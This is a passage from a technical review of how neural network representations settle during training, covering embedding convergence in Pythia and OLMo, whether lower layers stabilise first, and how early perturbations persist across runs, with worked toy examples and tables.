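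Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, followed these vectors through 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B. At each checkpoint, they calculated the distances between words and correlated them with outside evidence, such as people's ratings of how similar two words are, or whether two words are the same part of speech. This method compares whole patterns of distances, so it is closer to CKA than to neighbour overlap. In Pythia, the correlation with one set of human ratings reached roughly its final level within 10,000 steps. Most of the grammatical correlations peaked at around 15% of training (20,000 steps) and then fell slightly. OLMo gave similar results, except that its correlation with parts of speech kept rising.

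They then divided the 1,000 most frequent words by frequency into ten groups of 100, and compared the distances within each group during training with the final distances. The top 100 words converged much faster than even the next 100, and were the only group whose final distances didn't correlate with their random starting distances. For the less frequent words, part of the similarity that looks learned therefore comes from the random seed.

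This is probably because a word's input vector gets a learning signal only from batches that contain the word. Rare words therefore get few updates, although each update moves them further. Function words such as "the" and "of" also settled before words with a specific meaning, but they tend to be the most frequent words, so the study cannot separate the effect of word type from that of frequency. Even the slowest group in this comparison consists of common words, which appear much more often than a term like "estoppel".

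The vectors kept moving substantially after the correlations had levelled off. Papadimitriou and Prince compared the distances between words at steps 20,000 and 142,000 to find the pairs that had changed most. The pairs that had moved closest together consistently paired a rare technical noun with its plural. A plural is about the most obvious neighbour a noun could have, so these words were still approaching the right neighbour after the vocabulary appeared settled on average.

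The signal is clearer in some models than in others. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) describes an OLMo model whose embeddings changed less clearly during general pretraining than during the shorter stage that followed.

### Whole cases and longer runs

The closest evidence on whole cases, which are what auditors care about, comes from very small networks. In *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on an artificial decision problem. The problem had 500 past cases, each described by two numbers, and the networks predicted the payoffs of three possible actions. Training lasted 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

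At several checkpoints they worked out how much weight each past case has in the decision on a new one. If φ(x) is the representation of input x in the last hidden layer, and G is the sum of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over all past cases, the weight of case i is

αᵢ(x) = φ(xᵢ)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(x)

In practice they added a small constant to the diagonal of G to keep the calculation stable. The formula amounts to a dot product between whitened representations, so it is related to the neighbour list. However, it uses no distances, and a case with a large negative weight counts as much as one with a large positive weight.

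For each new input, Yan and colleagues took the 30 past cases with the largest weights and compared them with the top 30 at the end of training. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column below converts their averages into approximate counts.

| Epoch | Training loss | Jaccard index with final list | Shared cases out of 30 (approx.) |
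|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 184.7 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 100 | 84.7 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 0.54 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 25 |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 30 |

By epoch 500, almost 99% of the drop in loss had occurred, but nine of the 30 leading cases had yet to change. The lists changed more in the second quarter of training than in the first, when the network learned most of the task. The 18 cases shared at epoch 1 are far more than the two or so expected by chance. This may be because the inputs have only two dimensions and even an almost untrained network preserves much of their layout.

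These dates may not apply to language models, which are millions of times larger and usually see most of their data only once. But the result shows that a network can be close to its peak accuracy while the cases it bases its decisions on are still changing.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, used neighbour overlap and tracked it for longer than they first planned. A world model predicts the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. Theirs consisted of a fixed image encoder, which turns each frame into vectors, and a six-layer predictor that they trained. They tried several encoders in five simulated environments, such as a maze and a rope-manipulation task. Their fixed reference was the epoch 10 version of the predictor that planned best, which used an encoder called DINOv2-S.

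In most cases, two predictors agreed less on neighbours after one epoch of training than their raw encoders did, but their agreement had risen again by epoch 10. Training first disrupted the encoders' neighbourhoods and then built new ones that the predictors partly shared.

Li and colleagues also checked later checkpoints, at around epochs 20, 30 and 50. The broad ranking of the models held. The DINOv2-S predictor was still the most similar to the reference, and the one built on ResNet, an older type of image network, was the least similar in three of the environments. But individual scores rose, fell or levelled off, depending on the model and the environment.

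Using a checkpoint from the middle of a run as the reference, instead of the final one, has the advantage that the score does not have to rise as training continues. The DINOv2-S predictor scores 1 at epoch 10 because it is compared with itself, so any lower score afterwards means that its neighbours have changed. The result supports a stable ranking of models after epoch 10, but not stable neighbour lists.

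### Why broad distinctions come first

Some of these results make sense if networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) proved in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that this happens in a simplified network whose units only add and multiply by weights. Such a network can compute nothing more than a single matrix could, but its two layers of weights are enough to make it learn some distinctions faster than others.

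The network receives an item, such as a canary, and learns to predict its properties, such as "can move" and "can fly". The singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into separate distinctions, each with a strength s. The distinction between animals and plants is the strongest, because it accounts for more of the table than the distinction between birds and fish.

How much of a distinction the network has learned is the product of two weights, one in each layer. Call this product a. If the weights start out small and equal, each is √a. Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other weight times the remaining error, s − a. The product therefore grows at the rate

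da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

where τ sets the time scale and is larger when the learning rate is smaller. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

This is an S-shaped curve in which a grows very slowly near zero, then speeds up, and levels off at s. Stronger distinctions are learned earlier, in a time roughly proportional to 1/s. With only one layer of weights, the rate would be (s − a)/τ, and every distinction would be half learned after about 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

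Saxe and colleagues also showed that an item's coordinate along each distinction in the hidden layer is √a times its position on that distinction, so we can track which items are neighbours during training. As an example, we use twelve living things: three birds (a canary, a robin and a penguin), three fish, three trees and three flowers. The strengths are 9 for animal or plant, 3 for bird or fish, and 1 for songbird or penguin, with a₀ = 0.001. These numbers are invented, but the percentages follow from the formula.

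| Time (in units of τ) | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Songbird or penguin | What is fixed about the canary's neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99% | 3% | 0.4% | The five nearest are the other animals |
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 5% | The two nearest are the other birds |
| 5.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | The nearest is the robin |

At time 0.75, the five other animals are all nearly the same distance from the canary. The exact solution has no noise, but in a real network small random differences would decide which of them is nearest, and it could be a salmon. Comparing this checkpoint with the final one would give an overlap of 1 at k = 5 and, on average, about 0.2 at k = 1. The list of five is half settled by time 0.5, but the single nearest neighbour is not half settled until time 3.5.

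The network's outputs go through the same stages. Saxe and colleagues found that the network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and then falls. While the network separates only animals from plants, it assigns some of the canary's properties to the salmon.

The proof assumes small starting weights, slow learning and uncorrelated inputs. An earlier simulation of a more realistic, non-linear network produced the same order. Animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species from each other. The theory would also explain why rare nouns and their plurals arrive late, since a distinction based on few examples has low strength.

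Evidence of a similar order in real language models comes from shares of variance, not from neighbour lists. In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) grouped Pythia's vectors by the next token in the text, then sorted those tokens into ten broad categories. Up to step 16, differences between categories accounted for about 3% of the variance. Their share multiplied between steps 32 and 64 and peaked at 15 to 21% by step 512. It then fell to about 6% somewhere between steps 4,000 and 32,000, as differences between contexts accounted for more of the variance. In four of the six model sizes, it later grew again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8.

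The rise and the fall both fit the theory. In the example of the twelve living things, if each of the four classes contains one finer distinction of strength 1, the difference between animals and plants makes up nearly all of the variation at time 0.75 and about half at the end. Its share falls because the finer distinctions have grown, not because it has weakened. But the theory does not explain the later recovery, because in the simplified network, once the strongest distinction is fully learned, its share can only fall. Abrahao suggests that the recovery happens because predicting the next token still requires the categories, though he did not test this experimentally.

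The broadest categories had therefore been in place for thousands of steps when Pythia's token neighbours matched Mamba's at step 5,000. The theory also implies that long neighbour lists should settle before short ones. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used only k = 10, so they did not test this prediction.

### Why published dates disagree

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also computed CKA, after whitening, and it too reached its later level by step 5,000. In Diehl Martinez and colleagues' study, CKA was still at 0.7 to 0.8 after 20% of training, even in the model that converged fastest. Most of this gap probably comes from the different baselines. Diehl Martinez and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the same model's final state, so their curve has to rise to 1. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared Pythia with Mamba, and without whitening even the finished models score only about 0.52 on general text, averaged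 over layers. A checkpoint can therefore be as similar to Mamba as it will ever be while still far from its own final state. Whitening and the choice of vectors may also contribute to the gap.

The threshold matters just as much. In Yan and colleagues' table, cases settle between epochs 100 and 500 if the threshold is a Jaccard index of 0.5, between epochs 500 and 1,000 if it is 0.7, and in the second half of training if it is 0.8. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used a low threshold, counting a layer as an early converger if its CKA reached 0.45 within the first 10% of the run. The choice of k has a similar effect. As Koepke and colleagues note, overlap approaches 1 as k approaches the size of the reference set, so with a large enough k, neighbours count as settled before training begins.

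Studies also measure different parts of the network. Papadimitriou and Prince measured the vectors that enter the first layer, and Abrahao measured those of the next-to-last layer. Diehl Martinez and colleagues averaged over all layers. Earlier layers converged faster at every model size, so the average gives a date that is too late for the early layers and too early for the later ones.

A study can date a change only to the interval between two checkpoints. Diehl Martinez and colleagues used steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, then every 10,000 steps, so a change at step 5,000 would first appear in their data at step 13,000. Abrahao repeated his analysis on a 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 model and found the same early peak and later dip. But the model has no public checkpoints between steps 0 and 300, so he could not check whether its categories also appear at steps 32 to 64.

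He also describes a more basic error in an earlier version of his work, where software meant to load eight checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B silently loaded the final model eight times. This produced a perfectly flat curve, just as a model that settled at once would. He now checks that the weights at each OLMo 2 checkpoint are different.

The same percentage of training covers different numbers of tokens in runs of different lengths. The share of variance between categories reached its lowest point at similar token counts in Pythia (8 to 67 billion) and OLMo 2 (21 billion). Those counts are 3 to 22% of Pythia's 300-billion-token run but 0.5% of OLMo 2's 4-trillion-token run. If token neighbours also depend on the number of tokens, the 10 billion that Pythia needed to match Mamba would be less than 0.2% of Olmo 3's pretraining. The number of tokens is a better guide than the percentage, but it is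 still imperfect because the learning rate usually follows a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run.

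## Whether lower layers settle before higher ones

Many researchers believe that networks settle from the bottom up, with the layers nearest the input reaching their final state first. The evidence for this goes back to 2017, but almost none of it comes from neighbour lists. An average over all layers can hide large differences between them, which matters for audits because they often rely on a single high layer. The heartbeat interface, for example, searched for neighbours in the last hidden layer. If lower layers do settle first, those neighbours were among the last to settle.

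### Image networks and early freezing

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a plain convolutional network, which scans each image with small filters, and the other was a residual network, or ResNet, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They used SVCCA to compare every layer at many points in training with every layer at the end. In both networks, lower layers generally came to resemble their final state sooner than higher ones. The very top layers were an exception, perhaps because the labels determine the target output from the start.

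They then tried to exploit the order by training each layer for only part of the run. In the convolutional network, each layer stopped learning at a time proportional to its height, so layer 3 of a ten-layer network would freeze after 30% of training. In the ResNet, whole blocks froze in the same way. Freezing saves computation because the program no longer calculates updates for the frozen layers. Over ten runs, it also seemed to improve accuracy on new images.

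This shows that the networks could do without the later changes to their lower layers, but not that those changes were small. The higher layers kept training after each freeze, so they could adapt to whatever state the lower layers had reached. The gain in accuracy suggests that the lower layers had not settled, since freezing them would have made no difference if they had already stopped changing. Some of the gain might come simply from training fewer weights, and freezing the higher layers first would help test this.

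### Recurrent language models

Raghu and colleagues saw the same order in one LSTM, a kind of recurrent language model that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) used PWCCA to compare each LSTM layer during training with its own final state. Lower layers converged first in shallow models trained on two text collections, Penn Treebank and the larger WikiText-2, and in a deeper model trained on WikiText-2.

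When Morcos and colleagues gave every correlation equal weight, the pattern in the deeper model changed noticeably. Another of their experiments suggests why. Many correlations with the final state were still changing long after a network's performance had levelled off. The researchers compared an early checkpoint with the halfway point and picked out the 100 directions that matched best and the 100 that matched worst. The best-matched directions stayed stable for the rest of training, while the others soon lost nearly all correlation with the layer. The researchers regard the unstable directions as noise that the task does not need. An unweighted average counts them as heavily as the stable ones, so a layer with many of them looks unsettled.

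The weighted version probably reflects neighbours better, because directions along which the vectors hardly vary contribute little to Euclidean distance. But it still doesn't account for stretching, which can reorder neighbours.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison using cosine and Euclidean distance between a layer's activations during training and at the end. They found the same order, with much more noise. Some extra noise is expected because these distances count a harmless rotation as a change. The agreement shows that the order does not depend on CCA's invariance to linear changes. However, these distances compare a layer with its own later state, not one input with another, so the result is not direct evidence about neighbours.

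### A later test on Pythia

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, tested whether lower layers settle first in Pythia, using a method somewhat closer to measuring neighbours. ITDA describes a layer by a dictionary of the layer's own vectors. It goes through a text and approximates each token's vector with a fixed number of dictionary entries. It picks the entry that best matches the vector, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. If the final error is above a threshold, ITDA adds the token's original vector to the dictionary, labelled with its token and source text.

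The labels make it easy to compare checkpoints, because a researcher doesn't have to rotate one set of vectors onto the other. The researcher builds a dictionary for each checkpoint from the same text and calculates the Jaccard index of the two sets of labels, as Yan and colleagues did for lists of cases.

In the toy example, if case A is in the dictionary and case B points in nearly the same direction, B stays out because A already accounts for it. If training later moves B away from A, B enters the dictionary. The dictionary therefore depends on which inputs a layer treats as near-duplicates. It does not record which entries are close to each other, so two entries could swap neighbours without changing the score.

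ITDA is good at telling layers apart. Leask and colleagues compared copies of GPT-2 small trained from different seeds, checking whether each layer was most similar to the layer in the same position in another copy. This was true for 88% of layers with ITDA, 69% with CKA and 50% with SVCCA.

They then built dictionaries every 10,000 steps for all but the last layer of three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and compared them with the dictionaries at the final checkpoint. Only the first two layers converged, reaching a score of 1 in the last third of training, after about step 95,000. At the checkpoint just before the final one, the score was still lower for each successive layer. Since the three models have 6, 12 and 24 layers, most of the largest model was still changing by this measure when training ended.

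The result supports the bottom-up order but not the idea that lower layers settle early. It looks very different from Diehl Martinez and colleagues' finding that most layers of the larger Pythia models stabilise within the first 20% of training. Much of the difference comes from the threshold. That study counted CKA scores of 0.7 or 0.8 as stable, while a Jaccard index of 1 requires identical dictionaries. ITDA may also exaggerate small changes. It decides whether to add a vector to the dictionary based on the vectors already there, so one early difference can cause several later ones.

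### Neighbours that vote

The main study to use nearest neighbours across a network's layers is Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They trained three kinds of image classifier on four collections of images. They found each image's 30 nearest neighbours among the training images at the input, the output and a series of layers in between, and predicted its class by a vote of the neighbours' labels. The accuracies they report barely changed over a wide range of neighbour counts.

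An image's prediction depth is the lowest layer for which the nearest-neighbour votes at that layer and every layer above it agree with the network's final answer. In this invented example, the network labels a photograph "cat".

| Layer | Majority label among the 30 neighbours |
|---|---|
| Input | frog |
| 1 | dog |
| 2 | cat |
| 3 | dog |
| 4 | cat |
| 5 | cat |
| Output | cat |

The prediction depth is 4. The vote at layer 2 was also "cat", but it does not count because the vote at layer 3 was different. If all the votes had been "cat", including the one based on raw pixels, the depth would have been 0.

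Baldock and colleagues defined an image's learning time in the same way, as the training step from which the network's output always agrees with its final answer. For each collection, they trained 250 copies of VGG16, a convolutional network, on random 90% samples of the data, and calculated the prediction depth and learning time of the images left out. Images with a low prediction depth tended to be learned earlier. The correlation was 0.70 for CIFAR-10, 0.77 for house numbers, 0.79 for pictures of clothing and 0.83 for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

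The correlation between prediction depth and learning time has been linked to the finding that lower layers converge first. The link is plausible but indirect, because neither measure follows a layer through training. Prediction depth is measured from the layers of the finished network, and learning time from the output alone. A typical photograph of a cat may be easy for any classifier, including the lower half of a finished network and the whole of a half-trained one. The correlation could then arise even if all the layers settled together.

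The votes also depend only on the neighbours' labels, not on which images the neighbours are. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class. If a photograph's 30 neighbours were separate random draws of cats at two successive layers, both votes would be unanimous, but the lists would share only 0.6% of their members on average (30/5,000). Conversely, if 16 neighbours are cats and 14 are dogs, replacing two of the cats with dogs changes the vote, even though the two lists share 93% of their members (28/30). An auditor who reads the individual cases would therefore need a different measurement.

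In one experiment, however, the votes do imply that the neighbours changed between layers. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Early in training, the network tended to assign these images to their original classes, and it learned the false labels only later. The finished network showed the same sequence across its layers, with the neighbours' votes favouring the original class at first and the false label in higher layers. Each training image has the same label at every layer, so the majority could change only if different images became neighbours.

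The order in which layers settle can affect which layer an audit should use. Some test images resembled two classes, and the network tended to classify them correctly in its middle layers but wrongly at the end. For the 100 most extreme cases in an 18-layer ResNet, the full network was right 25% of the time, while the vote among neighbours at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time. For such images, the neighbours in the last hidden layer would be a poor guide, however well they had settled. Baldock and colleagues needed the true labels to find these images, so an auditor could not pick them out in advance.

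### Why lower layers might settle first

Researchers used to expect lower layers to converge more slowly, because the gradient, the signal used to adjust a network's weights, is calculated backwards from the output and can shrink on its way down. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) describes this "vanishing gradient" as the classic view, and reports that later numerical experiments showed that lower layers often converge faster.

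Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023) reported those experiments in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?* and call the pattern "layer convergence bias". They attribute this to lower layers having flatter minima. A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss, and it is flat if the loss rises slowly around it. They found that flatter minima make the gradients of lower layers more stable from step to step, and therefore a better guide to where the weights should go.

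The link between flatness and speed is less obvious than it sounds. Suppose that a single weight is at distance w from its best value and that the loss is ½hw², where h is the steepness of the curve. The gradient is hw, so a training step with learning rate η changes the distance to

(1 − ηh)w

With a learning rate of 0.1, a steepness of 1 reduces the distance by 10% per step and a steepness of 5 halves it, so the flatter curve is slower. But at a steepness of 19, the new distance is −0.9w, so the weight jumps over the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side, and the gradient reverses at every step. Above 20, the weight moves further away each time. Flatness therefore helps only if the alternative is steep enough for the weights to overshoot, or if random differences between batches have a similar effect. This may well be true of the higher layers in real networks, where large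 learning rates are common, but flatness alone does not guarantee it.

Chen and colleagues also found that lower layers tend to learn the low-frequency parts of the target function, which change gradually from one input to another, while higher layers usually learn the parts that change abruptly. This fits Saxe and colleagues' theory that networks learn broad distinctions before fine ones. If lower layers mostly learn the broad distinctions, they have less left to learn once those are learned.

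Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) list this explanation alongside two others in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*. One is that lower layers stay close to their random starting weights while higher layers move further from theirs. The other is that the gradient may vanish before it reaches the lower layers once the loss becomes small. They point out that it is unclear whether lower layers stop changing because they have reached their best state or because the gradient no longer reaches them.

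The freezing experiment is some evidence against vanishing gradients, at least in Raghu and colleagues' networks. Freezing the lower layers changed the accuracy. If those layers had already stopped receiving a useful signal, they would have been effectively frozen, and freezing them deliberately should have made no difference.

Representations in lower layers are likely to settle somewhat earlier even if every layer learns at the same speed, because each layer's representation depends on its own weights and those of every layer below it. Suppose that the remaining changes to each layer's weights would, on their own, replace 3% of an input's neighbours, and that these losses are independent. The overlap with the final list would then be 0.97 at layer 1 and 0.97¹², or about 0.69, at layer 12. Higher layers can compensate for some changes below them, such as a rotation, so the real effect may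 be smaller.

### Vision transformers and ResNets

The order also depends on the type of network. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (Sharon and Dar, 2024) compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Sharon and Dar trained most of their networks for 4,000 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks had fitted it perfectly. They kept the learning rate low and constant, so none of the changes they saw came from lowering it.

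Most studies of layer order compare each checkpoint only with the final one. Sharon and Dar instead used CKA to compare each layer with itself at many pairs of points in training, including the random start. On the resulting maps, periods when a layer changes little appear as blocks, with sharp changes between them. They related these blocks to three phases of training, in which the network first learns general patterns, then memorises unusual or mislabelled images, and finally continues to train after fitting all the data.

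In the vision transformer, the outputs of blocks 4 to 12, out of 12, moved from one phase to the next at the same time. In the ResNet, the changes were more gradual and less synchronised, and only some layers followed the phases, such as the first layer and the fourth block in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 without false labels. Sharon and Dar attribute the transformer's synchrony to its skip connections, which carry each block's input past the block and add it to the output. ResNets also have skip connections, so this explanation works only if the connections have a stronger effect in transformers, as earlier work on fully trained networks suggests.

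These results are evidence against layers settling one after another. When the vision transformer began to memorise unusual images, after it had learned the general patterns, its middle layers changed along with its top ones. The results do not rule out a weaker order, in which layers change at the same time but by different amounts, and the lower ones are closer to their final state throughout.

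That would also explain why Diehl Martinez and colleagues found that the earlier layers of Pythia, another transformer, converged faster. The two settings also differ in that language models usually see most of their data only once, so they may never go through a comparable phase of memorisation.

Sharon and Dar trained a sufficiently wide ResNet with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. The network performed best on new images before it had fitted all the training data. By the end of training, its first layer was more similar to its random starting state than to its state at that best point. They found the same in a two-layer convolutional network, but not in the vision transformer or with plain gradient descent. Their experiments showed that the effect required Adam's adjustment of step sizes. The lowest layer in the affected networks moved away from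 its starting state and later moved part of the way back, so it did not settle first.

### Correcting for the starting overlap

A layer can resemble its final state before it has learned anything. Studies that compare each layer with its final state may therefore mistake a head start for faster learning. One way to separate the two is to measure how much of the remaining distance a layer has covered:

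progress = (overlap now − overlap at start) / (1 − overlap at start)

This is the chance correction described earlier, except that the overlap between the untrained and final networks replaces the overlap expected by chance. Progress is 0 before training and 1 at the final checkpoint. The values below are invented.

| Layer | Overlap with final lists before training | Overlap with final lists now | Progress |
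|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.625 |
| Higher | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The lower layer's overlap is 0.25 higher, but its progress is only about 0.05 higher, so most of the gap in overlap was there from the start of training.

The head start can also distort when layers appear to settle. Suppose both layers learn at the same speed, with progress of 1 − e⁻ᵗ at time t, and count as settled once their overlap reaches 0.80. The lower layer needs progress of 0.50, which it reaches at time 0.69. The higher layer needs 0.79, which it reaches at time 1.56. The head start alone makes the lower layer appear to settle in less than half the time.

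Lower layers probably begin training with more of their final neighbours already in place than higher layers do. An untrained layer multiplies its input by a random matrix, and random matrices roughly preserve distances. If the matrix W has d rows and independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d, the average value of |Wx − Wy|² is exactly |x − y|². With normally distributed entries, the typical error is a fraction √(2/d) of the squared distance, or about 6% for 512 rows. An untrained first layer therefore keeps many of the neighbours that the raw inputs have, except where several candidates are at nearly the same distance. If the trained first layer also stays fairly close to the raw inputs, it will share some neighbours with the untrained one. Each further layer applies another random matrix and usually a non-linear step, so the resemblance to the inputs tends to weaken in higher layers.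 Training also tends to change the higher layers more.

Untrained networks can also resemble each other. Morcos and colleagues compared groups of image networks that had the same architecture but different random weights. Before training, the CCA distance between networks was 0.63 to 0.67, depending on their width, where 1 would mean no correlation. Training reduced it to between 0.28 and 0.47. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models using CKA and attributes part of their similarity to the transformer architecture, which gives them a "high-similarity starting point" before training. These comparisons are between different models, so they do not give the starting similarity between a layer and its own final state, but they do show that it should not be assumed to be zero.

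Progress can also be negative. In the ResNets that Sharon and Dar trained with Adam, the first layer's final state was closer to its random start than to its state when the network performed best on new images. Measured with CKA instead of overlap, the layer's progress at that earlier point was therefore below zero. With invented scores for similarity to the final state of 0.70 at the start and 0.50 at the earlier point, progress would be (0.50 − 0.70)/0.30, or −0.67. The uncorrected score of 0.50 would make the layer seem halfway to its final state.

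The correction magnifies small errors when the starting overlap is high. At a starting overlap of 0.95, a change of 0.01 in overlap changes progress by 0.20, so the noise floor can determine which layer appears to be ahead. Even after the correction, progress still has to reach 1 at the last checkpoint and higher representations still depend on more layers of weights, so a lower layer that makes faster progress has not necessarily learned faster.

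None of the main studies of layer order reports progress in this form. The papers by Raghu, Morcos, Leask, Diehl Martinez and their colleagues all give the uncorrected similarity to the final state. Sharon and Dar include the untrained network in their maps, which gives the starting values, but they do not use these values to rank the layers. In one experiment, Baldock and colleagues compared an untrained network with a classifier trained with a loss that did not reward confident answers. The neighbours' votes were only marginally more accurate in the trained network, and the training images grouped accurately by class only in its last layers. This shows how much of a neighbour-based score can be present without training, but the experiment compared finished networks, not points in a training run.

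Making the correction for neighbour lists would take little extra work, because every Pythia model has a checkpoint from before training. Until someone does, the evidence supports saying that lower layers are closer to their final state than higher ones for much of training, at least in the convolutional, recurrent and Pythia models studied. The evidence that lower layers learn faster is much weaker.

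An auditor needs the uncorrected overlap if the only question is how many of the current neighbours will remain at the end of training. The starting overlap is still worth checking because it affects how the neighbours should be interpreted. Two tenancy cases may be neighbours in a low layer of an untrained network only because they use the same words. If they are still neighbours after training, the list is stable, but this is not evidence that the model has learned to recognise a legal analogy.

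## How early differences between training runs persist

Two runs with the same architecture and data but different random seeds end with different weights. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* calls training highly path-dependent if small changes to the process can significantly alter how the final model generalises. For neighbour lists, the strongest version of this idea is that chance events in the first few per cent of a run determine which inputs end up as neighbours. In image classifiers, at least, tiny early differences grow into lasting ones. But most of the experiments compare networks by their loss or by CKA, and neither measure identifies individual neighbours.

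### Copying a network partway through training

The main tool is the spawning experiment, which Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. It has four steps:

1. Train a network, the parent, from random weights to a chosen step.
2. Make two copies of it, the children, which start with identical weights.
3. Train each child to the end on its own random sequence of batches.
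4. Compare the finished children, then repeat with other spawning times.

If child runs end up far apart when they branch off at the start of training but close together when they branch off at step 1,000, then something in the first 1,000 steps largely determined the outcome.

The usual comparison is the loss barrier. If the children's final weights are w and w′ and the loss is L, the barrier is

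max L(αw + (1−α)w′) − ½(L(w) + L(w′))

where the maximum is over all values of α from 0 to 1, which trace the straight line between the two sets of weights. If both children have a loss of 0.1 and the highest loss on the line is 1.5, the barrier is 1.4. Two networks with almost no barrier between them lie in the same "basin", a connected region of low loss. By this measure, Frankle and colleagues found that image classifiers stabilise early, after about 3% of the run for the small ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50.

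*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) studied ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in more detail. The barrier fell to zero for children spawned after two or three epochs of a 200-epoch run. These children still labelled some test images differently, but they disagreed less the later they were spawned. All the children trained at a constant learning rate until the distance between them had stabilised, so having less time to drift apart does not explain why later-spawned children agreed more. The basin therefore only partly determines the final network.

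Relations between inputs also kept changing after the basin was fixed. Fort and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table that gives, for each pair of inputs, how strongly a small training step on one would affect the output for the other. The kernel records which inputs the network treats as related, though it isn't a list of neighbours. It changed fastest in the first few epochs, then continued to change at a slow, constant rate. To test when it became good enough for the task, they froze it at various points and continued training with the frozen version. Freezing it after three or four epochs gave less than about a third of the error of freezing it at the start, but matching ordinary training required waiting 30 to 90 epochs, or 15 to 45% of the run, before freezing.

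*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the spawning experiment and also measured the curvature of the loss along the line between the children. When the children were spawned late, the curvature varied more along the line than the loss did. Two networks can therefore differ in ways that don't show up in the loss along the path between them.

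The barrier between two networks is an especially poor guide to whether their neighbours differ. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. One unit outputs max(x, 0) and the other outputs max(−x, 0), and the network outputs their sum, |x|. A second network has the same units in the opposite order. Halfway between the two networks, each unit's incoming weight is 0, the average of 1 and −1, so the output is 0 for every input. The barrier is high, but the two networks have identical neighbour lists, because swapping two coordinates doesn't change any distances.

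Two networks can also have different nearest neighbours with no loss barrier between them. If a network's output does not depend on a hidden unit's activation, the unit's incoming weights do not affect the loss, so two networks that differ only in those weights have no barrier between them. The activation still contributes to the distances between representations, so it can change which neighbours are nearest.

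### Changing a single weight

In an ordinary spawning experiment, the child networks train on different batches for the rest of the run and keep diverging because of it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one moment. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 to a chosen step, made two copies and slightly changed the weights of one. Both copies then trained on the same batches in the same order, with the same random alterations to the images, so any difference between them at the end came from that one change.

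Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier at the end. Equally small changes made only 0.5% of the way through the run had much less effect. By the halfway point, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced a barrier. The early drop in sensitivity came during warm-up, the first 2% of the run, when the learning rate was still rising. A longer warm-up and a wider, shallower design each made the network less sensitive, but even together they did not eliminate the barrier from changes made at the start.

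The title refers to the idea that a butterfly flapping its wings could alter the weather weeks later. The comparison is loose, because small differences grow exponentially in textbook chaos, whereas here neither the barrier nor the distance between the copies' weights did.

The copies probably compute different functions, rather than learning the same neurons in a different order, as in the network with swapped units. Kwok and colleagues tested for this by searching for the reordering of one copy's neurons that brought its weights closest to the other's, but reordering did not reduce the barriers. The search is approximate and could have missed a better match, though earlier studies had used the same method to reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights.

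Their comparison of representations also suggests this. They used angular CKA, the angle whose cosine is the CKA score. The angle is 0 for identical representations and π/2 (about 1.57) for completely dissimilar ones. Earlier and larger changes led to larger angles in the last block of layers. Copies with no barrier between them still had an angle above zero. In the ResNets, averaging the outputs of the two copies also gave better accuracy when the angle was larger, presumably because the copies made different mistakes. As the earlier example of swapped cases showed, we cannot tell from these angles how many neighbours changed.

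Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, ran a similar experiment but compared the copies at many points during training. In VGG-16, they found a substantial barrier only when they made the tiny change before about step 2,500 and compared the copies after that step. In ResNet-20, the cutoff was around steps 100 to 500. Two copies can therefore seem to be in the same basin for thousands of steps and still end up in different ones. Comparing two runs at an early checkpoint may badly underestimate how much they will differ later.

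After the turning point, the tangent kernel kept changing but stayed within a narrow range of angles around its earlier state. Zhou and colleagues call this the "cone effect". It limits how much the kernel's overall pattern can change, but a small change can still reorder candidate neighbours that lie at nearly the same distance.

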